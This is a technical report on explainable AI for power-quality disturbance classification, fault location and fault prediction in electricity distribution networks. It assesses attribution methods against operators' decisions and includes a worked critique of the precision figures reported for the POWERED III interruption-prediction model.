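# Explainable AI for power quality and fault prediction in electricity distribution: judging whether explanations are fit for operators' decisions

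## Power disturbances, faults and how AI predictions about them are explained

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a group of methods for showing why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. In electricity distribution, researchers and network companies apply these methods to models that classify voltage disturbances from recordings, locate short circuits, or estimate how likely a short circuit is in the coming days. Many of these models are deep neural networks, and nobody can tell why they gave an output by reading their many thousands of numerical weights. An explanation method adds something a person can inspect, most often a score for how much each part of the input, such as one cycle of the voltage wave, contributed to the output. This score is usually called an attribution. To decide whether to act on it, an engineer needs some knowledge of voltage disturbances and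 rather more of how the score is calculated.

### The distribution grid and its faults

Transmission lines carry electricity in bulk at high voltage. Distribution networks carry it from substations to homes and businesses at medium and low voltage, and the company that runs them is the distribution system operator (DSO). In this report, "operator" covers the people inside a DSO who may act on a model's output, including the dispatcher who switches lines from the control room, the analyst who works out afterwards what failed, and the planner who decides which cable to replace next year.

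A fault is an abnormal electrical condition, usually a short circuit, that can damage equipment or cut supply. Martinez-Velasco, Serrano-Fontova and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on Methods for Detection, Classification and Location of Faults*, define it slightly differently, as any abnormal condition that involves the failure of a component, and divide faults into two types. In a shunt fault, current escapes from a conductor to another conductor or to earth, and phase current rises unusually. In a series fault, a conductor breaks, and phase voltage rises unusually. Faults on distribution networks cause most of customers' supply interruptions. High-impedance faults are hard to detect. They can occur when a live conductor drops onto sand, asphalt or a tree branch, and the current may be too small to trip a fuse or relay, which can leave a live wire on the ground.

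A fault in one part of a network often causes a disturbance elsewhere. A short circuit on one feeder (a line that leaves a substation to serve an area) lowers the voltage at the substation, so customers on neighbouring feeders experience a brief voltage sag. When a breaker opens, the voltage on those feeders recovers, but customers on the faulted feeder lose supply.

### What each disturbance does to the voltage wave

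European public networks supply a sine wave at 50 Hz, so one cycle lasts 20 ms. Engineers write the healthy wave as $x(t)=\sin(\omega t)$ with $\omega = 2\pi\cdot 50$, and measure voltage in per unit, where 1 stands for the nominal value. A power-quality disturbance is a departure from that wave. Singh (2020), in *A Research Review on Detection and Classification of Power Quality Disturbances*, collects the formulas with which researchers simulate the common ones. The sag shows the pattern:

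$$x(t) = [1-\alpha\, g(t)]\sin(\omega t), \qquad g(t)=u(t-t_1)-u(t-t_2)$$

Here $u$ is a step from 0 to 1, so $g(t)$ equals 1 between $t_1$ and $t_2$ and 0 elsewhere. With $\alpha=0.4$, the wave drops to 60% of its height at $t_1$ and recovers at $t_2$.

| Disturbance | What happens to the wave | Simulated form in Singh |
|---|---|---|
| Sag (or dip) | Its height falls, then recovers | $[1-\alpha g(t)]\sin(\omega t)$, $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9, for 1 to 9 cycles |
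| Swell | Its height rises, then recovers | $[1+\alpha g(t)]\sin(\omega t)$, $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.8, for 1 to 9 cycles |
| Interruption | It all but vanishes | The sag formula with $\alpha$ above 0.9 |
| Oscillatory transient | A fast ripple rides on it and dies away | $\sin(\omega t)+\alpha e^{-(t-t_1)/\tau}\sin(2\pi f t)\,g(t)$, $f$ from 300 to 900 Hz, for 0.5 to 3 cycles |
| Flicker | Its height pulses slowly, and lamps pulse with it | $[1-\alpha\sin(2\pi\beta t)]\sin(\omega t)$, $\beta$ from 5 to 20 Hz, $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.2 |
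| Harmonics | Components at multiples of 50 Hz bend its shape in every cycle | Third, fifth and seventh multiples added, each at 0.05 to 0.15 |
| Notch | A short bite goes missing, again and again | A bite 0.1 to 0.4 deep and 0.2 to 1 ms wide, once per cycle |

Transients can also be impulsive, meaning a single spike in one direction. Lightning can cause one, and so can ordinary switching. *EGFC* (2020), which describes a classifier for streams of grid data, gives the example of a motor that produces a 1,000-volt spike when someone turns it off.

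The boundaries between these classes are less firm than the table suggests. Singh limits a sag to one second. powerquality.blog's *Standard EN 50160* (2021), a summary of an older edition of the European standard for supply voltage, allows dips of up to a minute, and *Sparse Linear Models applied to Power Quality Disturbance Classification* (2015) uses one minute as the boundary between short and long sags. The disagreement is worse for interruptions. The blog sets the threshold at 1% of the declared voltage and the simulation formula sets it at 10%, so a voltage that falls to 5% for a tenth of a second is a dip under the blog's rule and an interruption under the formula's. The current edition of the standard, published in Britain as BSI's *Voltage characteristics of electricity supplied by public electricity networks* (2025), lists a clarification to dips and swells among its changes. Anyone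 setting labels for a classifier should work from that text rather than a summary.

Flicker shows how far a simulation can drift from the grid. *Sparse Linear Models* lists it as a pulsation below 25 Hz with a magnitude of 0.1% to 7% of nominal voltage. Singh's simulated flicker is deeper, at 10% to 20%. *Multiple Power Quality Event Detection and Classification using Modified S Transform* (2019) gives a formula in which the factor of 5 to 20 multiplies $\omega$ itself. Taken literally, this produces pulses at 250 to 1,000 Hz, too fast for the eye to see. Jopri, Sutikno and colleagues (2026) note in *Explainable AI for harmonic fingerprinting and voltage sag diagnosis* that simulated data remain in wide use because real recordings are noisy and specific to their site. These differences matter because a classifier trained on simulated waves learns the formula, so "flicker" on an operator's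 screen means whatever waveform the formula produced.

The distinction between continuous phenomena and voltage events also matters for explanations. CEER, the council of European energy regulators, reports that the 2010 revision of EN 50160 separated the two. A sag is an event with a start and an end, so an attribution map can be checked for whether it highlights the right part of the recording. Harmonics run through the whole recording, so it makes no sense to ask which cycle contains them. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026), in *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation*, call a disturbance simple if it has a single component and complex if it superimposes or strings together several, such as a sag with flicker.

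### Waveforms, hourly trends and phasors

The waveform is the most detailed record of a disturbance. Chen and colleagues use 640 samples at 3.2 kHz, covering ten cycles, or a fifth of a second, with 64 samples per cycle. A recorder at this rate cannot represent frequencies above 1.6 kHz, yet *EGFC* simulates oscillatory transients at 1 to 2.5 kHz. A spike shorter than a third of a millisecond can also fall between two samples. Jopri and colleagues say that tracing harmonics to their source across several feeders requires a rate above 28.8 kHz.

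Many meters keep far less data. An hourly power-quality trend holds one value per hour for quantities such as voltage, harmonic distortion and the imbalance between phases. Engineers can use it to track slow changes, such as rising distortion at a transformer, but a five-cycle sag is lost in the hourly average unless the meter also stores the hour's lowest voltage. Phasor measurement units produce a third kind of record. Many times a second, they reduce the wave to a magnitude and an angle and stamp each pair with satellite time, so engineers can compare angles measured at the same moment at distant substations.

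An attribution cannot be more detailed than the model's input data. If the input is hourly trends, an attribution method may trace an alarm to "harmonic distortion on Tuesday afternoon", but no method can determine from the model when a cable joint first arced.

### Classifying, locating and predicting

Martinez-Velasco and colleagues describe fault diagnosis as detecting that a fault has occurred, classifying it, and then estimating its location. Predicting a fault before it happens is a different problem, and explanations have to meet different demands in each case.

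Classification is the easiest task to check because all the evidence is in the recording the model receives, and an engineer can look at it. The model returns a probability for each class. The network that Chen and colleagues study has sixteen classes, covering fifteen disturbance types and the healthy wave.

Fault location means finding where on the network a fault has occurred. Two methods that predate machine learning are still the benchmarks. An impedance method divides voltage by current at the substation during the fault and converts the result into distance. If a line has a reactance of 0.35 ohms per kilometre and the measured reactance is 1.4 ohms, the fault is 4 km away. On a branched feeder, though, several points may be 4 km away, and the customers along the way disturb the calculation. A travelling-wave method uses the pulse that a fault sends down the line at close to the speed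 of light. If a recorder measures a gap $\Delta t$ between the pulse and its reflection from the fault, the distance is $v\,\Delta t/2$, so a timing error of one microsecond shifts the answer by about 150 metres on an overhead line. The method therefore needs high sampling rates, which Martinez-Velasco and colleagues think make it costly to apply. *Critical review of fault localization techniques in the age of smart grids* (2026) treats machine learning as one family of methods alongside these two and those that use voltage sags or synchronised phasors. A learned model may return a distance or the name of the line it ranks highest. The repair crew eventually finds the damage, so the prediction can be checked afterwards.

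A fault-prediction model might output a 12% chance of a fault on a given feeder within a week, based on inputs such as weather, equipment age and recent disturbances. Martinez-Velasco and colleagues write that the occurrence of faults "can be hardly predicted or avoided". If a planner replaces a joint because of an alarm and nothing fails, nobody learns whether the joint would have failed, and better models will not change this. An explanation of the alarm also cannot be checked against a visible disturbance, because the predicted fault has not happened yet.

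### How the explanation methods work

Some models need no added explanation, because an engineer can read their rules or weights directly. For the others, staff depend on a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure computes after training. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the main procedures into a common notation. Let $x$ be the input and $f(x)$ the model's score for the class of interest, such as the probability of a sag. Nearly every method also needs a reference input $x'$, a neutral value that represents a missing part of the input. Sarpong and Commey's central claim is that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method", and for voltage waves the choice of $x'$ is an assumption that has real consequences.

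**Occlusion** is the simplest. Blank a stretch of the waveform, run the model again, and record how far the probability falls. In the form that Chen and colleagues use, a window slides along the wave, and the score of window position $t$ is

$$R_t = f(x) - f(\tilde{x}^{(t)})$$

where $\tilde{x}^{(t)}$ is the recording with that window set to zero. Their window is one cycle long and moves an eighth of a cycle at a time, which gives 73 positions in a ten-cycle recording. Each sample then receives the average score of all the windows that covered it, eight of them for a sample away from the edges, so the finished map is somewhat blurred.

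For example, a classifier might label a recording a sag with probability 0.95. When an analyst blanks cycle 4, the probability falls to 0.40. When the analyst restores cycle 4 and blanks cycle 8 instead, the probability is 0.94. Each cycle's score is the drop in probability, which is $0.95-0.40=0.55$ for cycle 4 and $0.95-0.94=0.01$ for cycle 8. The output evidently depended on cycle 4 and barely on cycle 8.

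A full cycle at zero volts is itself an interruption, so blanking cycle 4 both removed part of the sag and inserted a different disturbance. Either change could have lowered the sag probability, which leaves it unclear how the model depended on that cycle. The result for cycle 8 slightly favours the removal of the sag as the cause, since inserting the same artificial interruption there had almost no effect. Real interruptions raise the opposite problem. If the voltage in cycle 4 was already zero, blanking it changes nothing, and its score is exactly zero however much the model relied on it.

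The way maps are presented can also mislead readers. Chen and colleagues take the absolute values of the scores and rescale each map to run from 0 to 1. This makes the maps comparable in shape, but readers can no longer see whether blanking lowered or raised the probability, and a map whose largest score was 0.02 looks as vivid as one whose largest was 0.55.

**LIME** (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) blanks many parts at once. Divide the recording into ten cycles and describe each altered copy by a list $z$ of ten ones and zeros, where 1 means "kept" and 0 means "blanked". Generate a few hundred such copies at random and run the model on each. Then fit a linear formula to the results:

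$$\min_{w}\ \sum_k \pi(z_k)\Big[f(x_{z_k}) - \big(w_0+\textstyle\sum_i w_i z_{k,i}\big)\Big]^2 + \Omega(w)$$

The weight $\pi$ gives more influence to copies that resemble the original, and $\Omega$ penalises formulas with many terms. The coefficient $w_4$ is the attribution of cycle 4. The operator therefore sees a description of the simple formula, which describes the model only as well as the formula fits it. The copies are random, so a second run can give different coefficients. This affects the explanation's stability, which is how little it changes when the input, the random seed or the trained model changes slightly.

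**Shapley values** come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a payoff fairly among players. In machine learning the players are the $d$ parts of the input, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the parts in the set $S$ are present. The attribution of part $i$ is its average contribution over all the orders in which the parts could join:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

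Shapley values can give credit to redundant parts of a signal that occlusion scores at zero. Suppose a sag fills cycles 4 and 5, and the model returns 0.95 when either cycle is present and 0.05 when both are removed. Occluding exactly one of these cycles gives it a score of zero, because the other keeps the output at 0.95. Shapley values average each cycle's contribution over the two orders in which the cycles can be added. Cycle 4 adds 0.90 if it is added first and nothing if it is added second, so it scores 0.45. Cycle 5 scores the same, and together they account for the whole 0.90.

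Calculating Shapley values exactly means considering every subset of the inputs. Ten cycles have 1,024 subsets, which is manageable, but 640 separate samples have $2^{640}$. **SHAP** (Shapley additive explanations) is a family of methods that reduce the computation by estimating the values or by using the structure of particular models. Its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, usually the average prediction. *Correlations Matter in Explanations for Energy Systems* (Nikoltchovska, Pütz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prediction of 0.8 and a baseline of 0.6, where SHAP divides the difference of 0.2 among the inputs.

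SHAP explanations can depend heavily on how the software fills in a "missing" input. Most SHAP software draws values without regard to the other inputs, which can create impossible cases, such as 10 gigawatts of solar power at four in the morning. The alternative is to draw only values that are consistent with the inputs still present. To compare the two, Nikoltchovska and colleagues built data in which the target was $x_1+2x_2$ plus noise, and added a third input, $x_3$, that had no effect on the target but was correlated with $x_2$. Methods of the first kind gave $x_3$ at most 1% of the total importance. Methods that account for correlation gave it 28% to 29% when the correlation was strongest, and cut the share of $x_2$ from about 66% to 39%. They call the first answer true to the model and the second true to the data, and suggest that the second may serve operators better. That seems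 right for someone studying the grid, but it is much less clear for an operator deciding whether to believe a particular alarm, because the alarm came from the model, which made almost no use of $x_3$.

**Integrated gradients** works for models with smooth outputs. It moves from the reference input to the real one in small steps, and at each step measures how sensitive the output is to each sample:

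$$\phi_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+a(x-x')\big)\,da$$

These scores add up to $f(x)-f(x')$. For voltage waves, the first factor, $x_i-x'_i$, causes problems with either of two baselines. If $x'$ is zero, a stretch of zero voltage gets a score of zero, which is the interruption problem again. Halfway along the path, the model's input is also the whole recording at half its height, which is a deep sag whatever the recording contains. If $x'$ is instead a clean sine wave matched to the recording, $x_i-x'_i$ is zero wherever the wave is healthy, so all the nonzero scores fall inside the disturbance. Multiplying by this factor would put them there even if the model were badly trained or had random weights.

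**Masks for graph neural networks** serve models that read the network as a diagram, with nodes for the points where lines meet and edges for the lines. Each node repeatedly combines its own measurements with messages from its neighbours, so after three rounds it has received information from up to three lines away. A mask method gives each edge $e$ a number $m_e$ between 0 and 1, scales the messages on that edge by it, and searches for the smallest set of edges that preserves the output:

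$$\min_{m}\ -\log f(G\odot m)+\lambda\sum_e m_e$$

Here $G\odot m$ is the diagram with its messages scaled down, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for keeping an edge. GNNExplainer, the best-known version, adds a term that pushes each $m_e$ towards 0 or 1. Opening a real line would reroute current and change measurements across the feeder, whereas the mask scales down messages and leaves every measurement unchanged, so the result does not show a dispatcher what switching would do. A highlighted line is one whose messages the prediction depended on, and the fault may be somewhere else. If two lines carry much the same information, the penalty favours keeping one and dropping the other, and a different random start may reverse the choice.

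The methods disagree because so many choices are built into them. Sarpong and Commey cite an earlier comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 means identical order and 0 means no relation). Agreement this low is a concern for an operator who sees only one of the six explanations.

### Physical agreement, faithfulness and plausibility

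An explanation can be right in at least two senses. Physical agreement is how well an attribution matches the place or time of the real disturbance, and faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model used. People easily mistake a third property, plausibility, for either of these. Plausibility is how convincing an attribution looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful.

In a hypothetical ten-cycle recording, cycle 4 contains a real but shallow sag, which a second meter confirms but which is easy to miss by eye. Cycle 7 contains a large, harmless spike, and cycle 9 contains a faint click from the recorder's own electronics. Most of the sags in the model's training data came from recorders with this click, and the model learned to detect the click. It therefore labels the recording a sag, which is correct, but it does so because of the click rather than the drop in voltage.

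The analyst on duty might see one of three maps. A map that highlights cycle 4 has physical agreement, since the sag is there, but it is unfaithful because the model did not use that cycle. The analyst sees nothing wrong in cycle 4 and finds the map odd. A map that highlights cycle 9 is faithful but misses the sag, and it looks like a malfunction to the analyst. A map that highlights cycle 7 convinces the analyst because the spike there is the most dramatic thing on the screen, even though the map matches neither the sag nor what the model used.

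If the sag is deep enough to see, the first map also becomes plausible. The label is correct and the map points at the sag, so any engineer would approve it. But the model is still detecting the click, and it will begin to miss sags when the DSO replaces its recorders. Engineers could not have foreseen this from the approved map, but they could have from the faithful map if they had been willing to believe it.

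Researchers can measure physical agreement by comparing an explanation map with the known start and end of a disturbance. They test faithfulness by altering the inputs or the model and checking what happens to the output. They need people to judge plausibility. A good result on one of these measures does not imply a good result on the others.

### How explanation methods entered the field

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques for energy and power systems* (Machlev, Heistrene and colleagues, 2022) is the reference review for power systems. It argues that power engineers must justify their decisions, which is hard when a recommendation comes from a model that nobody can follow. The review was hopeful about XAI but recognised its difficulties. TalTech, the Estonian university of one of its authors, listed "incorrect confidence", standardisation and security among the obstacles.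 Two other reviews of the time gave faults a prominent place. *AI Explainability and Governance in Smart Energy Systems* (2022) named fault detection, diagnosis and prediction among the most important challenges in energy systems, partly because grids cross large, uninhabited and difficult terrain. *Review on Interpretable Machine Learning in Smart Grid* gave fault diagnosis its own section.

By 2024 there was enough work on maintenance alone for a separate survey, *Explainable AI (XAI) in Smart Grids for Predictive Maintenance* (2024), and later reviews could report statistics on the methods used. Arabzadeh and Frank (2025), in *A Four-Dimensional Analysis of Explainable AI in Energy Forecasting*, examined 50 studies and found that post-hoc methods, especially SHAP, were dominant at 62%. Only 23% of the studies reported how much computation the explanations required, and the lack of rigorous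 robustness tests was a critical gap. The review covers forecasts of load, price and renewable generation but excludes fault detection, so the 62% figure is at best weak evidence about the methods used to explain fault predictions.

Jopri and colleagues reviewed 108 studies of harmonics and voltage sags and found SHAP and LIME prominent. Maged, Haridy and colleagues (2026) looked at industrial machinery in general in *Explainable artificial intelligence in fault detection and diagnosis*. They also found SHAP prominent, but found limited use of LIME, partly because it scales poorly. Both methods appear in recent disturbance classifiers. Altun, Alpsalaz and colleagues (2026) apply SHAP in *Explainable DL Based Classification for Power Quality Disturbances in Renewable-Energy-Integrated Distribution Networks*, and Uzel (2026) applies LIME in *An explainable hybrid deep learning approach for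 power quality disturbance classification*. The newest approach uses a language model to put the explanation into words, as in *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework* (2026).

Operators are most likely to encounter SHAP, followed by LIME in power quality applications, but a method's popularity is weak evidence that it is fit for their decisions. Both methods work with whatever inputs the developer supplies, and Jopri and colleagues complain that existing methods often rank features without showing clearly when in the recording they mattered. Occlusion does show this, and Chen and colleagues chose it partly because its maps were the most physically consistent in earlier tests on disturbance classifiers. Speed limits all three methods. Protection and control often have to act within 3 to 10 cycles (60 to 200 ms at 50 Hz), and a later explanation can only help someone reviewing the event afterwards.

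Jopri and colleagues also warn that an explanation can be plausible without agreeing with the physics, because a model trained on incomplete or poorly labelled data may yield "convincing feature attributions without reflecting the actual physical disturbance mechanism". They propose building circuit laws into the models and validating explanations in the field. Both would help, but neither would catch the problem in the recorder click example, where the map lies exactly on the sag even though the model never used the sag.

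## Stating the operator's decision and the criteria an explanation must meet

Whether an explanation is good enough depends on the decision it will support, so the DSO should write that decision down before anyone looks at an attribution map. For example, a classifier that detects recorder clicks instead of sags does little harm if an analyst uses it only to count sags for a monthly summary, at least until the DSO changes its recorders, but much more if a planner uses its labels to decide which transformer to replace. The written statement should cover who acts, what their options are, how long they have, and the consequences of each kind of mistake. "Better insight into the grid" is too vague, because nobody could tell when the insight had been wrong.

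A usable statement of the decision might read as follows. A dispatcher has about four minutes to choose between closing a breaker onto a cable section, feeding the section from a neighbouring line, and leaving it off while a crew drives out. Closing the breaker onto a fault could injure someone, while leaving a healthy section off would cut supply to 800 customers for an hour.

### The dispatcher, the analyst and the planner

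Lalli (2019), in *Development Needs in Automatic Fault Location, Isolation and Supply Restoration*, interviewed three Finnish DSOs about how their dispatchers restore supply. When measurements do not show where a fault is, dispatchers resort to trial switching. They open a switch partway along the feeder, close the substation breaker, and see whether the breaker trips. If it does, the fault lies between the substation and the switch; otherwise, the fault lies beyond the switch or has cleared by itself.

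Dispatchers work quickly when restoring power. At Kajave, the only one of the three DSOs that already used automatic restoration every day, an automatic sequence took about four minutes on average, and an experienced dispatcher could do it faster. Another of the three told Lalli that data on forest height and wind existed but that dispatchers had no time to analyse them during a fault.

The work is also dangerous. Closing a breaker onto a faulted cable can damage the cable, and because digging causes many cable faults, someone may be near the fault when the breaker closes. Closing a breaker onto a faulted overhead line in a dry summer can start a forest fire. Drawing supply from a neighbouring feeder can trip that feeder as well.

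Chowdhury and Li (2026), in *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration*, give their software a similar list of options: reconnect a load, repair a line, close a tie switch (a normally open link to another line) or start a local generator. The software simulates several plans and calculates the voltages and line loadings each would produce. A language model then explains why one plan was chosen and the others rejected. Such an explanation suits dispatchers, who often want to know what is wrong with the obvious alternative. However, Chowdhury and Li tested the plans only on simulated feeders and give a single example of the explanations.

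The analyst has a narrower decision, which is whether to send the control room an estimate of the fault's location as an indication of where to search or let the crew search without it. For *Interpretation of the Machine Learning Fault Classification Model Results Using Explainable Features*, Georgiou (2022) worked with Alliander, the largest Dutch DSO, where software classifies each fault and then estimates its distance. The fault type determines which formula converts the recorded voltages and currents into an impedance, so a wrong type gives a wrong location. For faults involving two or three phases, Alliander accepts an error of 0.05 ohms, or 500 metres at 0.1 ohms per kilometre. It accepts about 1.5 km for single-phase faults, because the properties of the earth make the calculation less certain.

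A planner chooses whether to inspect, repair or replace equipment that still works, and usually has far more time.

| | Dispatcher restoring supply | Analyst locating a fault | Planner scheduling maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Close onto the section, feed it from elsewhere, or leave it off and send a crew | Send the estimated location to the control room, or withhold it | Inspect, repair or replace now, or wait |
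| Time | Minutes | Minutes while customers are off supply; days if the fault cleared itself | Days or weeks for an inspection, months or years for a replacement |
| Cost of following a wrong output | Injury, damaged equipment, a second feeder lost | A crew searches the wrong section | A wasted visit, or healthy equipment scrapped |
| Cost of ignoring a right output | A longer outage | A slower search and a longer outage | An interruption that maintenance could have prevented |
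| When the mistake shows | Within seconds, if the breaker trips | When the crew finds the damage | Often never |

### What DSOs have asked for

The Finnish DSOs were discussing automation in general rather than explanation methods, but their requests also apply to explanations. They preferred simple logic that works reliably to a system that covers every special case. They wanted a clear record of what the automation had done and a message when something had gone wrong, but none of them asked for a ranking of input variables. If the software could not confirm the position of a switch after several attempts, they wanted it to stop and hand the fault over to the dispatcher.

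American utilities have different priorities. T&D World's *Utility Leaders Say Trust, Integration and Human Oversight Will Determine AI Adoption* reports on a 2026 panel, mostly about using AI to inspect lines and substations. Erin Henley of Duquesne Light asked for "repeatability over accuracy" because repeatability gives field staff confidence. Matthew Rogers of Dominion Energy wanted results inside the mapping and asset-management software that staff already use. The panel also wanted to know, before sending out a crew, why a system had flagged a defect. Repeatability is reasonable to want, but it is a poor substitute for accuracy, because a repeatable model that mistakes a recorder click for a sag will do so every time.

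The clearest statement for planners comes from a July 2026 session on AI for investment decisions held by Ofgem, Great Britain's energy regulator. According to Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026), participants concluded that a company should not base a major investment on a recommendation that nobody can explain or challenge. They wanted to see the data, assumptions and reasoning. These are the participants' views, not Ofgem's policy. Ofgem itself advises companies, in *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)* (2026), to fit explanations to their audience and to let users escalate outputs that look incorrect, biased or opaque.

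Trust is a bad criterion for an explanation, because a convincing but false explanation would meet it. Nearly everyone in this discussion still asks for it. Georgiou, for instance, writes that fault analysts must understand the model and grid operators must trust it. A DSO instead needs appropriate reliance, meaning that operators follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. The regulator comes close to this by warning in its guidance against both overconfidence and a lack of trust.

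### Seven criteria and their tests

Each criterion below follows from part of the operator's decision. The options determine what an explanation must distinguish, the time available limits how long it can take to compute and read, and the costs determine how strict the tests should be.

| Criterion | What the operator needs | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Physical agreement | The explanation points to the real disturbance | Compare it with the known start and end of the event, or with the place where the crew found damage |
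| Faithfulness | The explanation shows what the model used | Alter the highlighted inputs and check that the output changes more than when other inputs change |
| Stability | The same event gives the same explanation | Add noise the size of the meter's error, change the random seed, retrain the model, and compare the results |
| Speed | The explanation arrives while the choice is still open | Time it from the event to the screen on the DSO's own computers, including the slowest cases |
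| Checkability against other evidence | A second source can confirm or refute it | Take past alarms and count how often staff could settle the matter from another meter, a relay log or a crew's report |
| Comprehensibility | The person who acts understands it in the time available | Ask operators, against the clock, what the model relied on and what they would do next |
| A signal of when not to rely on it | Doubtful cases carry a warning | Compare error rates with and without the warning, and count the correct outputs it would have held back |

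Researchers elsewhere in the energy field already measure some of these criteria. In *Toward Transparent Load Disaggregation*, Batic, Stankovic and Stankovic (2024) scored explanations of models that estimate the consumption of single appliances from a household's total. They measured faithfulness, robustness to small changes in the input (a part of stability), and complexity, since even a faithful explanation is no use to a reader if it marks every input as important. These scores can be computed without an operator, but a low complexity score only suggests that a dispatcher could follow the explanation, and confirming it requires a test with dispatchers.

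The decision also determines how accurate and how fast an explanation must be. If Alliander can tolerate an error of 500 metres, an explanation that highlights the right cable but the wrong joint 200 metres away is good enough for sending a crew, but not for deciding which joint to dig up. An explanation that takes ten minutes is too slow for a dispatcher but fast enough for a planner.

An explanation needs to be checkable because a fault and a bad measurement can look alike. *Reliable Electricity Distribution Using a Digital Twin Based on Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Olsen, Schwefel and Madsen, 2024) describes a project that compares measurements with a continuously updated computer model of the grid. A short circuit makes the two diverge, but so do wrong transformer parameters, missing data and an outdated network diagram. An attribution to "low voltage at substation 12" could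 be faithful in each of these cases. The operator would need a second source, such as a neighbouring meter, to tell whether the voltage had really fallen.

Alliander's fault locator withholds a location if the recorded wave is too irregular, so dispatchers already have a signal of when not to rely on it. Among other things, the root-mean-square value of the voltage and current must exceed 0.6 of the peak (a pure sine wave gives 0.71), and two consecutive cycles must indicate the same fault type. The rule also excludes some faults that can be located. Experts later calculated locations for the withheld faults by hand, and several were correct. Georgiou's revised scheme recovered four such faults in the test data. Withholding doubtful locations in this way needs no explanation method, and it may protect a dispatcher better than an attribution map would.

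The importance of each criterion differs across the three decisions. A dispatcher can do little with an explanation that is slow or includes no warning, even if it is faithful. An analyst can check physical agreement against the repair crew's findings in case after case. A planner depends most on faithfulness and checkability, because the outcome seldom reveals a mistake.

### Checking the prediction before its explanation

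An explanation of a false alarm can meet every criterion except physical agreement. If it is faithful, it accurately describes how the model went wrong. A developer can use that to repair the model before anyone depends on it, but it doesn't help a crew that has already driven to a healthy substation. Operators should therefore see evidence that the predictions are worth acting on before they spend time on the explanations.

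Part of that evidence is a comparison with what the DSO already uses. Georgiou made one: on the same held-out faults, the new scheme had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and detection) of 95.1%, against 93.3% for Alliander's existing rules. For alarms, the central figure is precision, the share of alarms that turn out to be right. The decision determines how high it has to be:

$$\text{break-even precision}=\frac{\text{cost of acting on an alarm}}{\text{benefit of acting on a correct alarm}}$$

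Suppose an inspection costs €2,000, an interruption costs €40,000, and an inspection after a correct alarm prevents the interruption half the time. Inspecting after a correct alarm then avoids €20,000 in interruption costs on average, so inspecting after every alarm saves money if more than 10% of alarms are correct.

### A worked case: POWERED III

In *POWERED III*, Strelzoff, Cvijic and colleagues tried to predict interruptions at 25 substations on a single grid, using 18 months of power-quality data that included 78 interruptions. Each monitor recorded hourly extremes on about 600 channels. The team selected 14 of these and calculated how voltage, power and current had varied over the previous 3, 7, 14 and 21 days. Their model uses gradient-boosted decision trees, in which each small tree corrects the errors of those before it. Each day, it estimates the probability of an interruption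 at each substation within the next 21 days.

On later data from the same substations, the model reached an AUC of 0.78, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen day before an interruption higher than a randomly chosen normal day 78% of the time. With an alarm threshold of 0.7, it detected about 80% of interruptions, with a false-positive rate near 20%. The median warning came about eight days before the interruption.

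A reader could easily take these figures to mean that four alarms in five are right. They do not mean that, because the false-positive rate is a share of normal days and not of alarms, and there are far more normal days than days before an interruption. Bayes' rule gives the precision. Let $s$ be the detection rate, $r$ the false-positive rate and $\pi$ the base rate, which is the share of days that are positive:

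$$\text{precision}=\frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi+r\,(1-\pi)}$$

Strelzoff and colleagues put the share of pre-interruption days at about 0.6%. This gives

$$\frac{0.8\times0.006}{0.8\times0.006+0.2\times0.994}\approx 0.024$$

or 2.4%. In 1,000 station-days there would be about 5 correct alarms and 199 false ones. With 25 substations, staff would see about five false alarms every day and a correct one every eight days or so.

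But the 0.6% does not fit the way Strelzoff and colleagues describe their labels. They write that they labelled each day by whether an interruption occurred in the next 21 days. Twenty-five substations over 18 months give about 13,700 station-days. If each of the 78 interruptions makes the 21 days before it positive, there are up to 1,638 positive days, or 12%. The 0.6% is what one gets by dividing 78 by 13,700, so it looks like the share of days on which an interruption happened. With a base rate of 12%, precision is

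$$\frac{0.8\times0.12}{0.8\times0.12+0.2\times0.88}\approx 0.35$$

In the inspection example, precision determines whether a €2,000 inspection is worth its cost. The average benefit is €480 at 2.4% precision and €7,000 at 35%, though the second figure is on the high side because several alarms before one interruption need only one inspection. A planner cannot tell from the published numbers which precision applies.

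Even a precision of 35% may be an overestimate. The 80% is the share of interruptions detected, and a single alarm in the 21 days could count as a detection. If so, fewer than 80% of positive days would have an alarm, and precision would be below 35%. The utility had also picked these substations because they gave trouble. At ordinary substations with a fifth as many interruptions, the base rate would be 2.4% and the same model would have a precision of about 9%.

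Strelzoff and colleagues also report a much better result, eight of ten interruptions detected with no false positives, at four substations they call representative. These four seem unrepresentative, because at the average rate for the 25 substations they would have had one or two interruptions in the test period, not ten. The paper is inconsistent about whether that period ended on 30 March or in April. If it ended in March, the four substations contributed 232 station-days, and the 21-day windows before the ten interruptions could cover up to 210 of them, leaving few normal days on which a false alarm was possible. If the false-positive rate across all 25 substations was near 20% and these four had none, the rate at the other 21 must have been slightly above 20%. The abstract's phrase "minimal false positives" describes only the four substations.

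These figures also undermine the claim that the probabilities are calibrated. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, and Strelzoff and colleagues write that days with a stated probability of 70% should see interruptions about 70% of the time. They rely on Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve that converts raw scores into probabilities. The curve preserves the order of the scores, but the probabilities still have to be checked against new data. Every alarm has a stated probability of at least 0.7, so at least 70% of alarms would be right if the model were calibrated, but the reported rates imply that at most 35% are.

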